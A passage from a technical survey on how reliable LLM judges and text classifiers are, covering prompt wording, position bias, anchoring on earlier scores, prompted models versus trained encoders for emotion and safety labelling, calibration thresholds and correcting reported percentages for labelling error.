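Other questions in the prompt also affect a rating. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion, but 4 out of 5 when it rated several criteria together. When *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reordered the criteria in a scoring guide, a different candidate ranked first on 15% to 41% of the prompts.

### The withdrawn first version

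The first version of *JudgeSense* reported much larger disagreements on factuality. Nine judges each gave the same answer to both prompts in only about 63% of pairs. One of the five prompts asked whether a response contained factual errors, so "no" meant the response was accurate, whereas "yes" meant this in the other four. The scoring compared the raw words, so a judge that correctly answered "yes" to one prompt and "no" to the other was counted as contradicting itself.

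The five prompts form ten pairs, four of which include the inverted prompt, so a judge that never makes a mistake would score 60% if all pairs are equally common. The nine judges scored almost exactly 60% before Bellibatlu removed six of the 125 pairs as not equivalent, and 63% afterwards. The near-identical scores suggested that the benchmark was at fault. Correcting for the inverted prompt raised agreement to about 90% or higher.

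Another flaw in the two choice tasks was that the better text always came first. Eight of the nine judges answered "A" every time and received a perfect score for stability. This order made it impossible to tell whether a judge always recognised the better text or always picked the first one.

The coherence ratings had neither flaw, but they also changed in the current version, which has new prompts and items. Rewording agreement rose from 0.39 to 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 0.99 to 0.83 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude still scored higher, but the gap shrank from 0.60 to 0.14. A single stability score for a judge therefore depends heavily on the prompts used to measure it.

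In a later version, Bellibatlu tested only three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. Bellibatlu has withdrawn this claim too. The three judges behaved alike because they were closely related.

### Position and chance in choices between two texts

When a judge compares two texts, their order can decide the verdict. Padolsey combined results from eight models and found that they chose the second response about 61% of the time. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced this preference by 4 to 7 percentage points but often did not remove it. When the responses were labeled "(A)" and "(B)", an instruction to avoid position bias raised the preference for the second response by more than 5 points. The same instruction had different effects with other labels.

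These tests covered models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old. Padolsey gives few details of the methods and doesn't report the number of trials or a margin of error for these comparisons, so a change of 5 points could be partly chance. The code is public, so anyone can run the tests on newer models.

The direction and strength of the position preference depend on the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) presented pairs of summaries in both orders and counted the cases where a judge chose the same position both times. GPT-4o-mini did this in 300 cases and chose the second position in 91% of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 did it in 795 cases and chose the second position in all but one. DeepSeek V4 Flash did it in only 106 cases and chose the second position in 64% of them.

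*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges and found less position bias in the strongest models and in those that reason before answering. It measured this bias as the distance between 50% and the share of wins for the first position, which was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. A score near zero doesn't rule out order effects on single pairs. A judge that always picks the first text on half of the pairs and the second on the other half scores zero, even though every verdict depends on the order.

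A judge's verdict is less likely to be correct if it changes when the two answers are swapped. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges compared pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were correct 60% to 69% of the time. When the verdict changed, the original one was correct 47% to 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

Chance also affects such choices. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. The rates of changed verdicts given earlier, about 14% at a temperature of 1, are the share of verdicts that differ from a judge's most common one. Two runs disagree more often than that. If a judge picks one answer in 86% of runs and the other in 14%, two runs disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

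The paper tested wording on ten questions, with two prompts and 20 runs of each. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (ten questions for each of two judges). If we treat the cases as independent, the true rate could be from about 11% to 47%. Chance may have caused some of the changes, because the majority of 20 runs can flip even with the same prompt when a judge's verdicts are almost evenly split.

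Both judges also rated each answer separately from 1 to 10. The average gap between the two answers to a question was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and a single rating could easily be off by a point. The paper concludes that when a judge is forced to choose, its choice can suggest a difference in quality that its own ratings hardly support. However, most answers scored above 9, which left little room for the ratings to differ, so real differences in quality may not have shown up in them.

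GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer listed as A on 21 of the 29 questions, which the paper reports as a bias towards the first position. *BayesJudge* found the opposite tendency in the same model. GPT-4o-mini may have preferred the A answers because it had written all of them and favoured its own style, as the first paper acknowledges.

### Earlier scores in the prompt

Many systems give the judge more than the text it is scoring. If a reply fails a first check and is revised, the software may send the judge the earlier score along with the new version. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether the earlier score affects the new one. Anchoring, which is well documented in people, is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

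Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers chose that score at random from values below 4, so it contained no information about the text. They made 192,000 requests. The table shows the average change in rating for four of the models.

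| Model | Change in rating | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.04 | +4.2 points |

The average rating fell in all eight models, but for Llama 3.1 8B the interval includes zero, so its small drop could be due to chance. Measured in standard deviations of the ratings, the largest drops were 0.71 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.67 for GPT-4.1. The large number of requests makes the averages precise for these 20 texts but does little to show whether the results hold for other texts.

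Including an earlier score in the prompt sometimes mattered more than how high that score was. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave the digit "5" a probability of 0.93 when the prompt left out the attempt number and earlier score, and almost zero when it included them. Nearly all the probability then went to "4", whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The change may have come from the information that the text had failed before. The experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the score itself, because the attempt number and the score always appeared together.

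Showing the model an earlier label had a similar effect in a test closer to the shop's. GPT-4.1 sorted 441 messages from marketing campaigns into three classes and was scored against labels supplied by people. An older classifier had labelled 222 of the messages wrongly. GPT-4.1 was right on 21.6% of these on its own, and on 11.3% when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. The classifier had labelled the other 219 correctly, so for these the researchers put a wrong earlier label in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and GPT-4.1 switched to the supplied wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly on its own.

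These figures measure only the harm from wrong labels. The older classifier was right about half the time, which is better than guessing among three classes. Some reliance on its labels would therefore be reasonable, as with the manager's remark about the battery review.

A warning to disregard the earlier information gave mixed results. With the warning, the wrong labels caused no overall loss of accuracy on the campaign messages (95% interval from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6). The warning did not help with GPT-4.1's ratings of one summary, which fell by 0.46 points with it and 0.43 without it. Asking the model to analyse the text step by step increased the fall to 0.63 points. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant earlier scores out of the prompt.

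### Smaller and less consistent effects

Some changes to a judge's prompt or settings have little effect. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six judges score plans in which a model calls a series of software tools. Each judge gave a plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria, such as choosing the right tools. They compared these scores with a fixed program's scores and defined alignment as 100% minus the average distance between the two sets of scores.

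Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 changed alignment by at most 0.6 points for one combination of judge and plan-writing model, and by at most 0.25 for another. This suggests that temperature has little effect on average scores, but alignment can stay the same even when scores for single items change. If the program gives a plan 0.75 and the judge gives it 0.5 in one run and 1 in the next, the distance is 0.25 both times.

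The format of the judge's answer had a larger effect, but a format that improves one judge may do nothing for another or make it slightly worse. When Qwen3-32B assessed plans by Llama 3.3 70B, asking for a separate score on each criterion in a fixed format raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points compared with a free-form answer. When QwQ-32B assessed plans by the much smaller SmolLM3-3B, the same change raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 points on hard ones.

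The standard prompt without a reference answer told the judges to give full marks in doubtful cases. Changing this default to a score of 0.5 raised average alignment on hard requests by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B's plans and 0.5 points for GPT-5.4's. Defaulting to full marks does more harm when the plans contain more errors.

More detailed instructions can also make a judge less sensitive to small edits. Choi and colleagues added typing errors, line breaks or synonyms to the judges' prompts and measured how much the spread of quality within each rating varied between the versions. They treated a variation of up to 10% as acceptable. For GPT-4o's ratings of how natural chatbot replies sounded, the variation was 28% with basic instructions, 10% with detailed ones, and 1% when the model also reasoned step by step. But for GPT-4o-mini with detailed instructions, adding step-by-step reasoning raised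 the variation on the same criterion from 21% to 47%.

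## How prompted language models compare with trained encoders

A shop can avoid the effects of prompt wording by training an encoder on its own labelled reviews, because the encoder needs no instruction. The encoder's labels may be better or worse than those of a prompted language model, depending on the language model and on how closely new reviews resemble the training reviews.

For some time, trained models clearly outperformed prompted ones. In 2024, Bucher and Martini compared small models trained on labelled data with GPT-4 and Claude prompted without examples. According to Piccolo and colleagues, the small models did better on every task, including emotion labelling. Other studies of that period found that prompted models came close on simple sentiment but did worse on finer distinctions. Most of those studies used a single prompt, so an unlucky wording could explain part of the gap,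 and the language models they tested are now old.

### Emotions in ten datasets

In October and November 2026, Piccolo and colleagues ran a much broader comparison using ten datasets of social media posts and comments in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. Each system labelled 12,633 test texts as joy, sadness, anger or fear.

Five systems worked without labelled data. GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.5-2B are general language models, and the other three are decision models: TypeSafe AI's Jev, OpenAI Decisions (which runs on GPT-6 Luna), and the open Strands Decider 2B. All five received the same questions and short descriptions of the emotions, in Italian.

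Piccolo and colleagues compared the prompted language models with two encoders, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, whose developers had already trained them on emotion data in many languages. They trained each encoder further on one dataset at a time, then tested it on that dataset and on the others. The table gives mean macro-F1. XLM-EMO has results for only eight datasets because its developers had used the other two in training.

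| System | Further training | Ten datasets | Eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | None | 0.708 | 0.679 |
| OpenAI Decisions | None | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| GPT-6 Luna | None | 0.706 | 0.680 |
| Strands Decider 2B | None | 0.669 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | None | 0.571 | 0.533 |
| tabularisai | Same dataset as the test | 0.717 | 0.694 |
| tabularisai | Another dataset | 0.553 | 0.536 |
| XLM-EMO | Same dataset as the test | – | 0.690 |
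| XLM-EMO | Another dataset | – | 0.596 |

The three best prompted systems scored about one point below the encoder trained on the target dataset, but the results don't establish that they are equivalent to it. Piccolo and colleagues had decided to treat a difference of up to two points as negligible, so equivalence required the whole 90% interval for the difference to lie between −2 and +2 points. For Jev minus tabularisai, the interval ran from −4.0 to +0.7. Even if the true difference were zero, showing equivalence would take test sets about four to seven times as large.

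Averaging also obscures large differences between datasets. The three best prompted systems beat both encoders by 13 to 16 points on BRIGHTER, a set of German Reddit posts, but lost to them by 17 to 22 points on GoEmotions, a set of English Reddit posts.

The amount of training data may not fully explain the difference between the GoEmotions and BRIGHTER results. The encoders had 24,802 training texts for GoEmotions and only 1,388 for BRIGHTER, but two Italian datasets had about as few as BRIGHTER, and the prompted systems had no significant advantage on those. The meaning of the labels may also matter. In GoEmotions, "joy" combines many finer positive emotions. Jev labelled 306 of the 2,034 joy texts as anger and 169 as sadness, compared with 126 and 40 for tabularisai. An encoder can learn such a convention from examples, but a prompted model has only the written description. A fuller description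 might help, as it did for the TREC questions about dates, but the experiment did not test one.

For a dataset outside the study, Piccolo and colleagues estimate that Jev's lead over tabularisai could be anywhere from −22 to +20 points, so the shop would have to test both approaches on its own reviews. It should also expect harder cases than the study's, because the researchers removed 5,237 texts that expressed more than one of the four emotions, as many of the shop's mixed reviews do.

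### Stability and the decision format

Each prompted system ran with four versions of the question, which differed in wording and in the order of the emotions. The standard deviation of macro-F1 across these versions was 0.8 points for Jev, 0.9 for OpenAI Decisions, 1.2 for Strands Decider and 1.3 for GPT-6 Luna. For Qwen3.5-2B it was 7.3 points, and on one small dataset its scores on the best and worst versions were 31 points apart. Wording and order changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but order clearly affected Qwen, which chose the first option 10.6 percentage points more often than the 25% expected without a position preference. In the other four systems, the rate for each position was within 1.4 points of 25%.

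When the researchers reran the same prompts, GPT-6 Luna gave the same answer 95.4% of the time and Jev did so 98.9% of the time. Rerunning the prompts changed GPT-6 Luna's score about as much as changing the prompts did.

Qwen remained unstable when Piccolo and colleagues kept the same prompts but used label scoring instead of having it write its answer. Its mean macro-F1 changed by only 0.1 points, and it was still sensitive to the prompt and still favored the first option. Having to write the answer therefore does not explain the instability, although Roitman's argument about sequential text generation suggests it might. Unusable replies could not explain it either, since Qwen produced only six in 50,532 requests.

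Strands Decider starts from the same base model as Qwen3.5-2B. Its developers added a small set of trainable weights and an output layer that gives one probability per option, and trained it partly to reproduce the answers of the larger Qwen3.5-4B. It scored 9.7 points higher than Qwen3.5-2B and varied about a sixth as much across prompts. It also varied less than Qwen3.5-4B, whose standard deviation was about 2.5 points. Training can therefore make a decoder much more stable without changing its architecture.

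Two details complicate this comparison. Strands Decider's developers have not documented the data for its output layer, and that data could have included similar texts. The Italian instructions also put Qwen3.5-2B at a disadvantage. On the German, Spanish and French datasets, instructions in the language of the text raised its score by 6.2 points and cut the standard deviation from 7.5 to 3.6, but hardly changed the results of the three best systems.

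The decision format itself mainly saves time. OpenAI Decisions and GPT-6 Luna use the same model and were within one point of each other in accuracy, but GPT-6 Luna took 5.4 times as long when requests were sent one at a time. The decision model also returns a probability for every emotion, while GPT-6 Luna's interface gives only the probability of the chosen answer. The format compared less well with language models in an earlier evaluation called Emo-Jev, which also covered sarcasm and humour. Jev had a macro-F1 of 0.629, against 0.673 for the best of five language models, but each system ran only once.

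### Models that differ only in architecture

The emotion study compares systems that differ in size, training and architecture. Weller and colleagues' Ettin models remove most of these differences because they are matched pairs of encoders and decoders. On MNLI, an Ettin encoder beat a decoder more than twice its size.

Weller and colleagues also tried to convert the decoders into encoders by letting them attend in both directions and training them on up to 50 billion more tokens to fill in hidden words. On MNLI, the converted models did about as well as the original decoders, and an encoder with 400 million parameters still beat a converted decoder with 1 billion.

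Gisserot-Boukhlef and others (2025) found that this order, training first on next-word prediction and then on predicting hidden words, was better in nearly all cases. Weller and colleagues think the amount of training text explains the disagreement. The earlier study trained its models on 100 billion tokens, while the Ettin models were trained on up to 2 trillion. Next-word prediction lets a model learn from every token, while the Ettin encoders learned only from the 15% to 30% that were hidden. A decoder may therefore learn faster at first and lose its advantage later. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it directly.

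Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) make a comparison closer to the shop's problem in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained the 400-million-parameter Ettin pair on 29,095 requests to chat models, which people had labelled as safe or unsafe. They adjusted all the weights in some runs and used LoRA in others. LoRA leaves the existing weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the recall on safe and on unsafe requests.

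| Model | How it gives the label | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Classification layer | 84.6% | 82.6% |
| Decoder | Classification layer | 80.8% | 78.0% |
| Decoder | Written verdict | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Decoder | Written verdict, then a reason | 82.6% | 82.7% |

When both models had a classification layer and all their weights were trained, the encoder led by 3.9 points (95% interval 3.3 to 4.4). Having the decoder write its verdict instead of using a classification layer made no detectable difference, which agrees with the label-scoring result for Qwen. Architecture and training objective together therefore put the decoder about four points behind here. Some of this gap could come from the training settings, because the researchers never searched for the decoder's best learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). The gap also shrank as the training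 data grew, from 7.4 points with 4,000 requests to 3.9 with all of them.

Roy, M and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, make a stronger claim with less closely matched models. They used logic puzzles in which a model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, such as "kind and generous people are helpful". They trained several models on puzzles that took up to seven steps and tested them on puzzles of up to eleven. In a second test, they replaced the ordinary words with random characters.

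| Model | Training on the puzzles | Ordinary words | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (encoder) | Yes | 71% | 61% |
| Flan-T5 (encoder and decoder) | Yes | 76% | 54% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (decoder) | Yes | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 64% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | No | 93% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | No | 100% | 100% |

BERT did better than the trained decoder only on random characters. Flan-T5, which also contains an encoder, did almost as badly on them as the decoder. Roy and colleagues rely partly on another measure, the chance that a model gives a true statement a higher score than a false one. On ordinary words, this was 0.76 for BERT and 0.50 for Qwen, which is no better than guessing. On random characters, it was 0.60 for both. The two models also differ in pretraining data, and Qwen has about 15 times as many parameters as BERT.

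GPT-5, which Roy and colleagues assume is a decoder-only model, is the clearest counterexample because it solved every puzzle. They treat it as an exception that needs far more computation. It took about 90 hours on average to complete a test set that BERT finished in ten minutes, though the hardware differed. For this task, then, the decoder architecture increases the computation needed for a correct answer but does not prevent one.

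### Encoders as safety judges

Speed matters more when a company has to check every reply from a chat model before the customer sees it. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) at PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, trained two Ettin encoders to label replies as harmful or safe. They compared these encoders with several LLM judges and with LlamaGuard, a decoder that Meta trained for the same purpose. The test set had 42,899 replies to prompts from two public benchmarks.

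| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.743 | 0.792 | 0.767 |
| SorryBench judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.585 | 0.888 | 0.706 |
| JailbreakBench judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.781 | 0.507 | 0.615 |
| Ettin encoder, 150 million parameters | 0.519 | 0.578 | 0.547 |
| Ettin encoder, 400 million parameters | 0.304 | 0.854 | 0.449 |
| LlamaGuard 4, 12 billion parameters | 0.440 | 0.342 | 0.385 |
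| General safety judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.190 | 0.994 | 0.319 |
| StrongReject judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.172 | 0.900 | 0.289 |

Three LLM judges beat both encoders, and two did worse. The AILuminate judge had an advantage because it follows the scoring method of the benchmark that supplied 1,200 of the 1,400 test prompts.

The whole ranking is less reliable because the test labels came with the benchmark prompts, and nobody labelled the replies. A polite refusal and a full answer to the same harmful request therefore share a label, and a judge that correctly calls the refusal safe can lose points for it. The share of test items labelled harmful can also be calculated from the published figures, by multiplying the share of items a system flags by its precision and dividing by its recall. For the larger encoder, this is 13.4% × 0.304 / 0.854, or 4.8%. That is surprisingly low for two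 benchmarks about harmful behaviour, and it leaves unclear what the labels measure.

The encoders were trained on the majority vote of seven LLM judges, which agreed poorly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23. An encoder trained this way has no prompt, but it learns from labels that depended on the wording of the judges' prompts. On test items where the judges largely agreed, the encoders' F1 rose to between 0.80 and 0.90. Jeon and colleagues conclude that noisy labels limited the encoders more than their architecture did. However, keeping only these items also removes the difficult ones and favours models that imitate the judges.

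The speed measurements do not depend on labels. On the same machine, the smaller encoder checked 245 conversations per second and LlamaGuard 4 checked 1.3. Much of this difference reflects size, since LlamaGuard 4 has 80 times as many parameters. Jeon and colleagues recommend the encoders as a first filter that passes difficult cases to a larger model.

### Adjustable thresholds

The larger Ettin encoder caught more harmful items than the smaller one and raised more false alarms. A user can make the same trade within a single model if it returns probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability that a review is negative, $c_M$ the cost of missing a negative review and $c_F$ the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the review has the lower expected cost when

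$$p\,c_M > (1-p)\,c_F, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

If a missed complaint costs the shop nine times as much as an unnecessary phone call, the shop should call every customer whose review has a probability above 0.1 of being a complaint. A chat model that returns only the word "negative" doesn't let the shop set this threshold. The shop could tell the model to be more cautious, but this would move the threshold by an unknown amount.

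Decision models and label scoring also supply probabilities, so their thresholds can be adjusted as an encoder's can. The formula works only if these probabilities match the real frequencies, so that about 80% of the reviews given a 0.8 probability of being negative are negative. Piccolo and colleagues found that the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about 0.09 for the decision models, 0.13 for the encoders on their own datasets and 0.20 to 0.23 for the encoders on other datasets.

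Most of the error is easy to remove with labelled texts. Dividing all of a model's scores by a single constant, chosen using those texts, makes its probabilities less extreme without changing any label. This reduced the gap to about 0.05 or less for both the decision models and the encoders on their own datasets. A shop without labelled reviews of the new kind can't choose the constant this way, and a threshold that worked for last year's reviews may be wrong for this year's.

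### Loss of accuracy on new data

Trained encoders lose much of their accuracy on texts from a new source. In the emotion study, tabularisai lost 16.3 points when the test texts came from a different dataset, and XLM-EMO lost 9.5. The three best prompted systems then led tabularisai by about 15 points and XLM-EMO by about 8. Jev still led by an average of 7.1 and 4.8 points, respectively, when Piccolo and colleagues used the test results to pick the most useful training dataset for each encoder. Training on the wrong dataset can even lower an encoder's score. XLM-EMO scored 0.596 after such training, compared with 0.616 for the public version without further training.

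Alderete and colleagues found a similar reversal with safety labels. They compared their trained models with Ministral 3 8B, an instruction-tuned model that received only a prompt. WildJailbreak contains synthetic requests, ToxicChat contains real ones, and OR-Bench consists mostly of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Test | Trained encoder | Prompted Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data, balanced accuracy | 84.6% | 76.8% |
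| WildJailbreak, balanced accuracy | 69.6% | 77.7% |
| ToxicChat, balanced accuracy | 82.4% | 80.2% |
| OR-Bench, harmless requests flagged as unsafe | 27.1% | 2.6% |
| OR-Bench, harmful requests flagged as unsafe | 92.7% | 94.7% |

The table shows the trained classifier that did best on familiar requests. All the trained classifiers scored lower than the prompted model on WildJailbreak, and they flagged 27% to 66% of the harmless OR-Bench requests.

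A different threshold would not solve this, because the encoder also ranked the requests less well. When Alderete and colleagues set its threshold so that it caught as many harmful OR-Bench requests as Ministral did, it still flagged 30% of the harmless ones. The shop therefore can't judge an encoder only by its accuracy on reviews like those it was trained on. The result does not show that prompting generalises better, because Ministral is about 20 times larger and may have been trained on these public datasets.

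### Variation between training runs

Retraining an encoder on the same texts with a different random seed changes some of its labels, because the seed sets the new layer's starting weights and the order of the training texts. In the emotion study, the best and worst of three seeds differed by 1.8 points on average for tabularisai and 2.1 for XLM-EMO. If scores are normally distributed across seeds, the average gap between the best and worst of three is 1.7 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is about 1.1 to 1.2 points. The encoders' scores varied about as much with the seed as the best prompted systems' scores varied with the prompt.

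Individual labels also change between training runs. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) trained the encoder RoBERTa five times on each of four datasets. They used either the datasets' own labels or labels that Qwen2.5 7B generated from a prompt with three examples. The table shows the share of test texts that got the same label in all five runs.

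| Dataset | Original training labels | Training labels from Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.0% | 86.6% |
| Product categories | 95.2% | 69.4% |
| Political manifestos | 82.0% | 30.5% |
| Hateful and offensive tweets | 88.5% | 77.5% |

For the film reviews with original labels, two runs disagreed on about 5% of texts, judging by the agreement statistic. A similar share of GPT-6 Luna's emotion labels changed when the same prompts were run twice, though the tasks differ. By keeping one trained encoder, the shop can avoid this variation until it retrains.

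Training the encoders on labels from a language model made them much less consistent, which is another concern about the PwC encoders. Lu and Smith got better results by labelling the training texts several times with different examples in the prompt and using the original label for every text whose label changed. With this method, 81.5% of the manifesto test texts kept their label across runs.

Runs that score similarly on familiar texts can differ widely on new ones. Alderete and colleagues' 15 fully trained encoders all scored between 83.9% and 85.2% on the usual test set. On OR-Bench, they flagged a mean of 27.1% of harmless requests, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points.

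Training also requires choices that can matter as much as a prompt. With LoRA, the encoder's accuracy on a separate set of requests was 86.9% at the best learning rate, 83.6% at a conventional one and 68.0% at five times the conventional rate. A shop that trains an encoder therefore has to search for good settings instead of a good prompt, but it can compare them on its labelled reviews.

### Fixed label sets and label names

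If the shop wants a new label for reviews that ask a question, it can add a line to a prompted model's instructions. A standard encoder would need a new row of weights in its classification layer, and someone would have to find and label examples. Some older training reviews may also need relabelling, because a review labelled "mixed" could now belong to the new class.

Encoders that take label names as input avoid retraining, but their labels then depend on the names. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder*, measured this dependence in Ru-Jev, a Russian decision model built on a 307-million-parameter encoder. Ru-Jev takes the text and one option at a time as input and scores that option. The order of the options cannot affect the result, because the scores are independent until the final softmax.

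Beskorovainyi used 1,000 voice assistant requests, each with five candidate categories, and changed only the category names. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy. The training data for the later release contained several wordings of many labels.

| Category names | Earlier release | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words seen in training | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Department names | 83.5% | 86.9% |
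| Office slang | 64.8% | 78.0% |
| Jargon borrowed from English | 63.3% | 85.5% |
| Abbreviations | 40.3% | 37.9% |
| Letter codes with no stated meaning | 26.5% | 27.0% |

The last row reflects missing information, since nobody could match a request to an unexplained code. But slang and jargon have meanings, and the earlier release still lost more than 30 points on them. The larger gain on jargon probably overstates the benefit of the new training, because Beskorovainyi added some of the wordings to improve that score. The releases also differ in other ways. Even so, the shop should give such an encoder ordinary words rather than its own abbreviations, just as it would with a prompted model.

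### Input text that misleads an encoder

An encoder without a written instruction still depends on the wording of the text it classifies. Alderete and colleagues changed the requests without changing their meaning. Extra line breaks and quotation marks had little effect on the comparisons between models, but capital letters lowered the fully trained encoder's accuracy from 84.6% to 75.3%, and that of the decoder with a classification layer from 80.8% to 57.6%. Capitals change how the tokenizer splits words, so a familiar word can become a series of unfamiliar fragments. The shop's classifier could therefore be less accurate when an angry customer writes entirely in capitals.

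The OR-Bench results suggest another weakness. The trained models may have learned to treat certain words as signs of danger, whatever the request as a whole means. Similarly, if most of the shop's training reviews containing "scratched" are negative, an encoder may label "It hasn't scratched once" as negative.

The same risk applies to a prompted model, since the review is part of its prompt. The shop can rewrite its instructions until they work well, but it can't control what customers write. Alderete and colleagues tested capitals only on the trained models, so their results don't show whether trained or prompted models handle them better.

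### Fine-tuned decoders

A third option, besides prompting a decoder or training an encoder, is to train the decoder on labelled texts. Zhao and colleagues did this with Llama3-8B, which then outperformed a trained encoder. The Ettin decoder did worse than its encoder counterpart of the same size, so the main reason to train a decoder is that large ones are available. Weller and colleagues think an encoder with 3 billion parameters would probably beat the decoders of 7 billion or more that lead some rankings, but few encoders that large exist.

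A decoder can also learn from reasons for the labels. Alderete and colleagues had Ministral write a one-sentence reason for each training label, then trained the Ettin decoder to produce the verdict followed by the reason. With LoRA, this raised accuracy from 78.7% to 82.7%. Because the decoder gives its verdict before the reason, the benefit must arise during training. Replacing the reasons with a fixed sentence of similar length gave no gain, and using reasons from other requests with the same label gave about 60% of the original gain. Part of that gain may be due to a poor learning rate for the decoder trained without reasons, which reached 80.4% when the researchers halved the rate.

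The reasons also helped on unfamiliar text. With LoRA, adding them cut the share of harmless OR-Bench requests that the decoder flagged from 66% to 29%, and halved the loss from capital letters. Ministral itself, with only a prompt, flagged less than 3% of those requests.

Strands Decider also belongs to this middle group. The shop could add a label to its options without retraining, but someone would still have to word the question. For strong models with full instructions, such as GPT 5.4 in the tests by Çelebi and Penczynski, that wording had little effect on average accuracy, so the main reasons to train a smaller model are speed and cost.

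A decoder trained to write its label also receives fixed text around each request, and changing that text could change the label. Alderete and colleagues tried to measure this effect, but their program put each new version inside the original text instead of replacing it, so they left out the results. Until someone runs the test correctly, it is safest to use exactly the same surrounding text as in training.

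## What unstable labels do to results, and how to test and correct them

Even if the shop only needs accurate monthly totals, mislabelled reviews are a problem because the errors rarely cancel out. Each prompt produces different errors, so the choice of prompt can change the totals.

### How a prompt changes a percentage

Suppose 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 reviews (10%) complain about delivery, and the shop uses a model to count them. Sensitivity and specificity describe the model's errors under a given prompt. Sensitivity is the share of delivery complaints that the model labels as delivery complaints (the recall of that class), and specificity is the share of other reviews that it labels as something else.

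Prompt A has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. It finds 900 of the 1,000 complaints but also flags 450 of the other 9,000 reviews, so the shop counts 1,350 complaints, or 13.5%. Prompt B has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85. It finds 800 complaints and flags 1,350 other reviews, so the shop counts 2,150, or 21.5%. If the shop switched from A to B in June, complaints would seem to rise by more than half.

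Two prompts with the same accuracy can also give different totals. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 reviews are complaints. A prompt that misses 500 complaints and wrongly flags no other reviews is 95% accurate and gives a complaint rate of 5%. A prompt that finds every complaint but wrongly flags 500 other reviews is also 95% accurate, but it gives a rate of 15%.

If $\theta$ is the true share of complaints, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the reported share is:

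$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

The reported share is correct only when the number of missed complaints equals the number of false alarms. For prompt A, this happens when a third of the reviews are complaints. When the true share is lower, the reported share is too high because there are many other reviews to flag by mistake. Prompts often overcount rare labels for this reason.

### Correcting the percentage

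Rearranging the formula gives the true share:

$$p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0), \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For prompt A, this is (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.10. For prompt B, it is (0.215 − 0.15)/0.65 = 0.10, so both prompts now give the right answer.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. The shop doesn't know the sensitivity and specificity, so its staff have to label a random sample of reviews and compare their labels with the model's. With $n$ reviews labelled by the model, and $m_1$ complaints and $m_0$ other reviews in the staff's sample, the variance of the corrected share is approximately:

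$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

If the staff label 400 reviews, the 95% interval is about ±2.7 percentage points for prompt A and ±5.6 for prompt B. Using only the 400 staff labels gives ±2.9, so correcting prompt B's total gives a less precise estimate than not using the model. By Lee and colleagues' formula, when 10% of texts are complaints and sensitivity equals specificity, both must be at least 93% for the correction to beat the staff labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbot replies, met the equivalent condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

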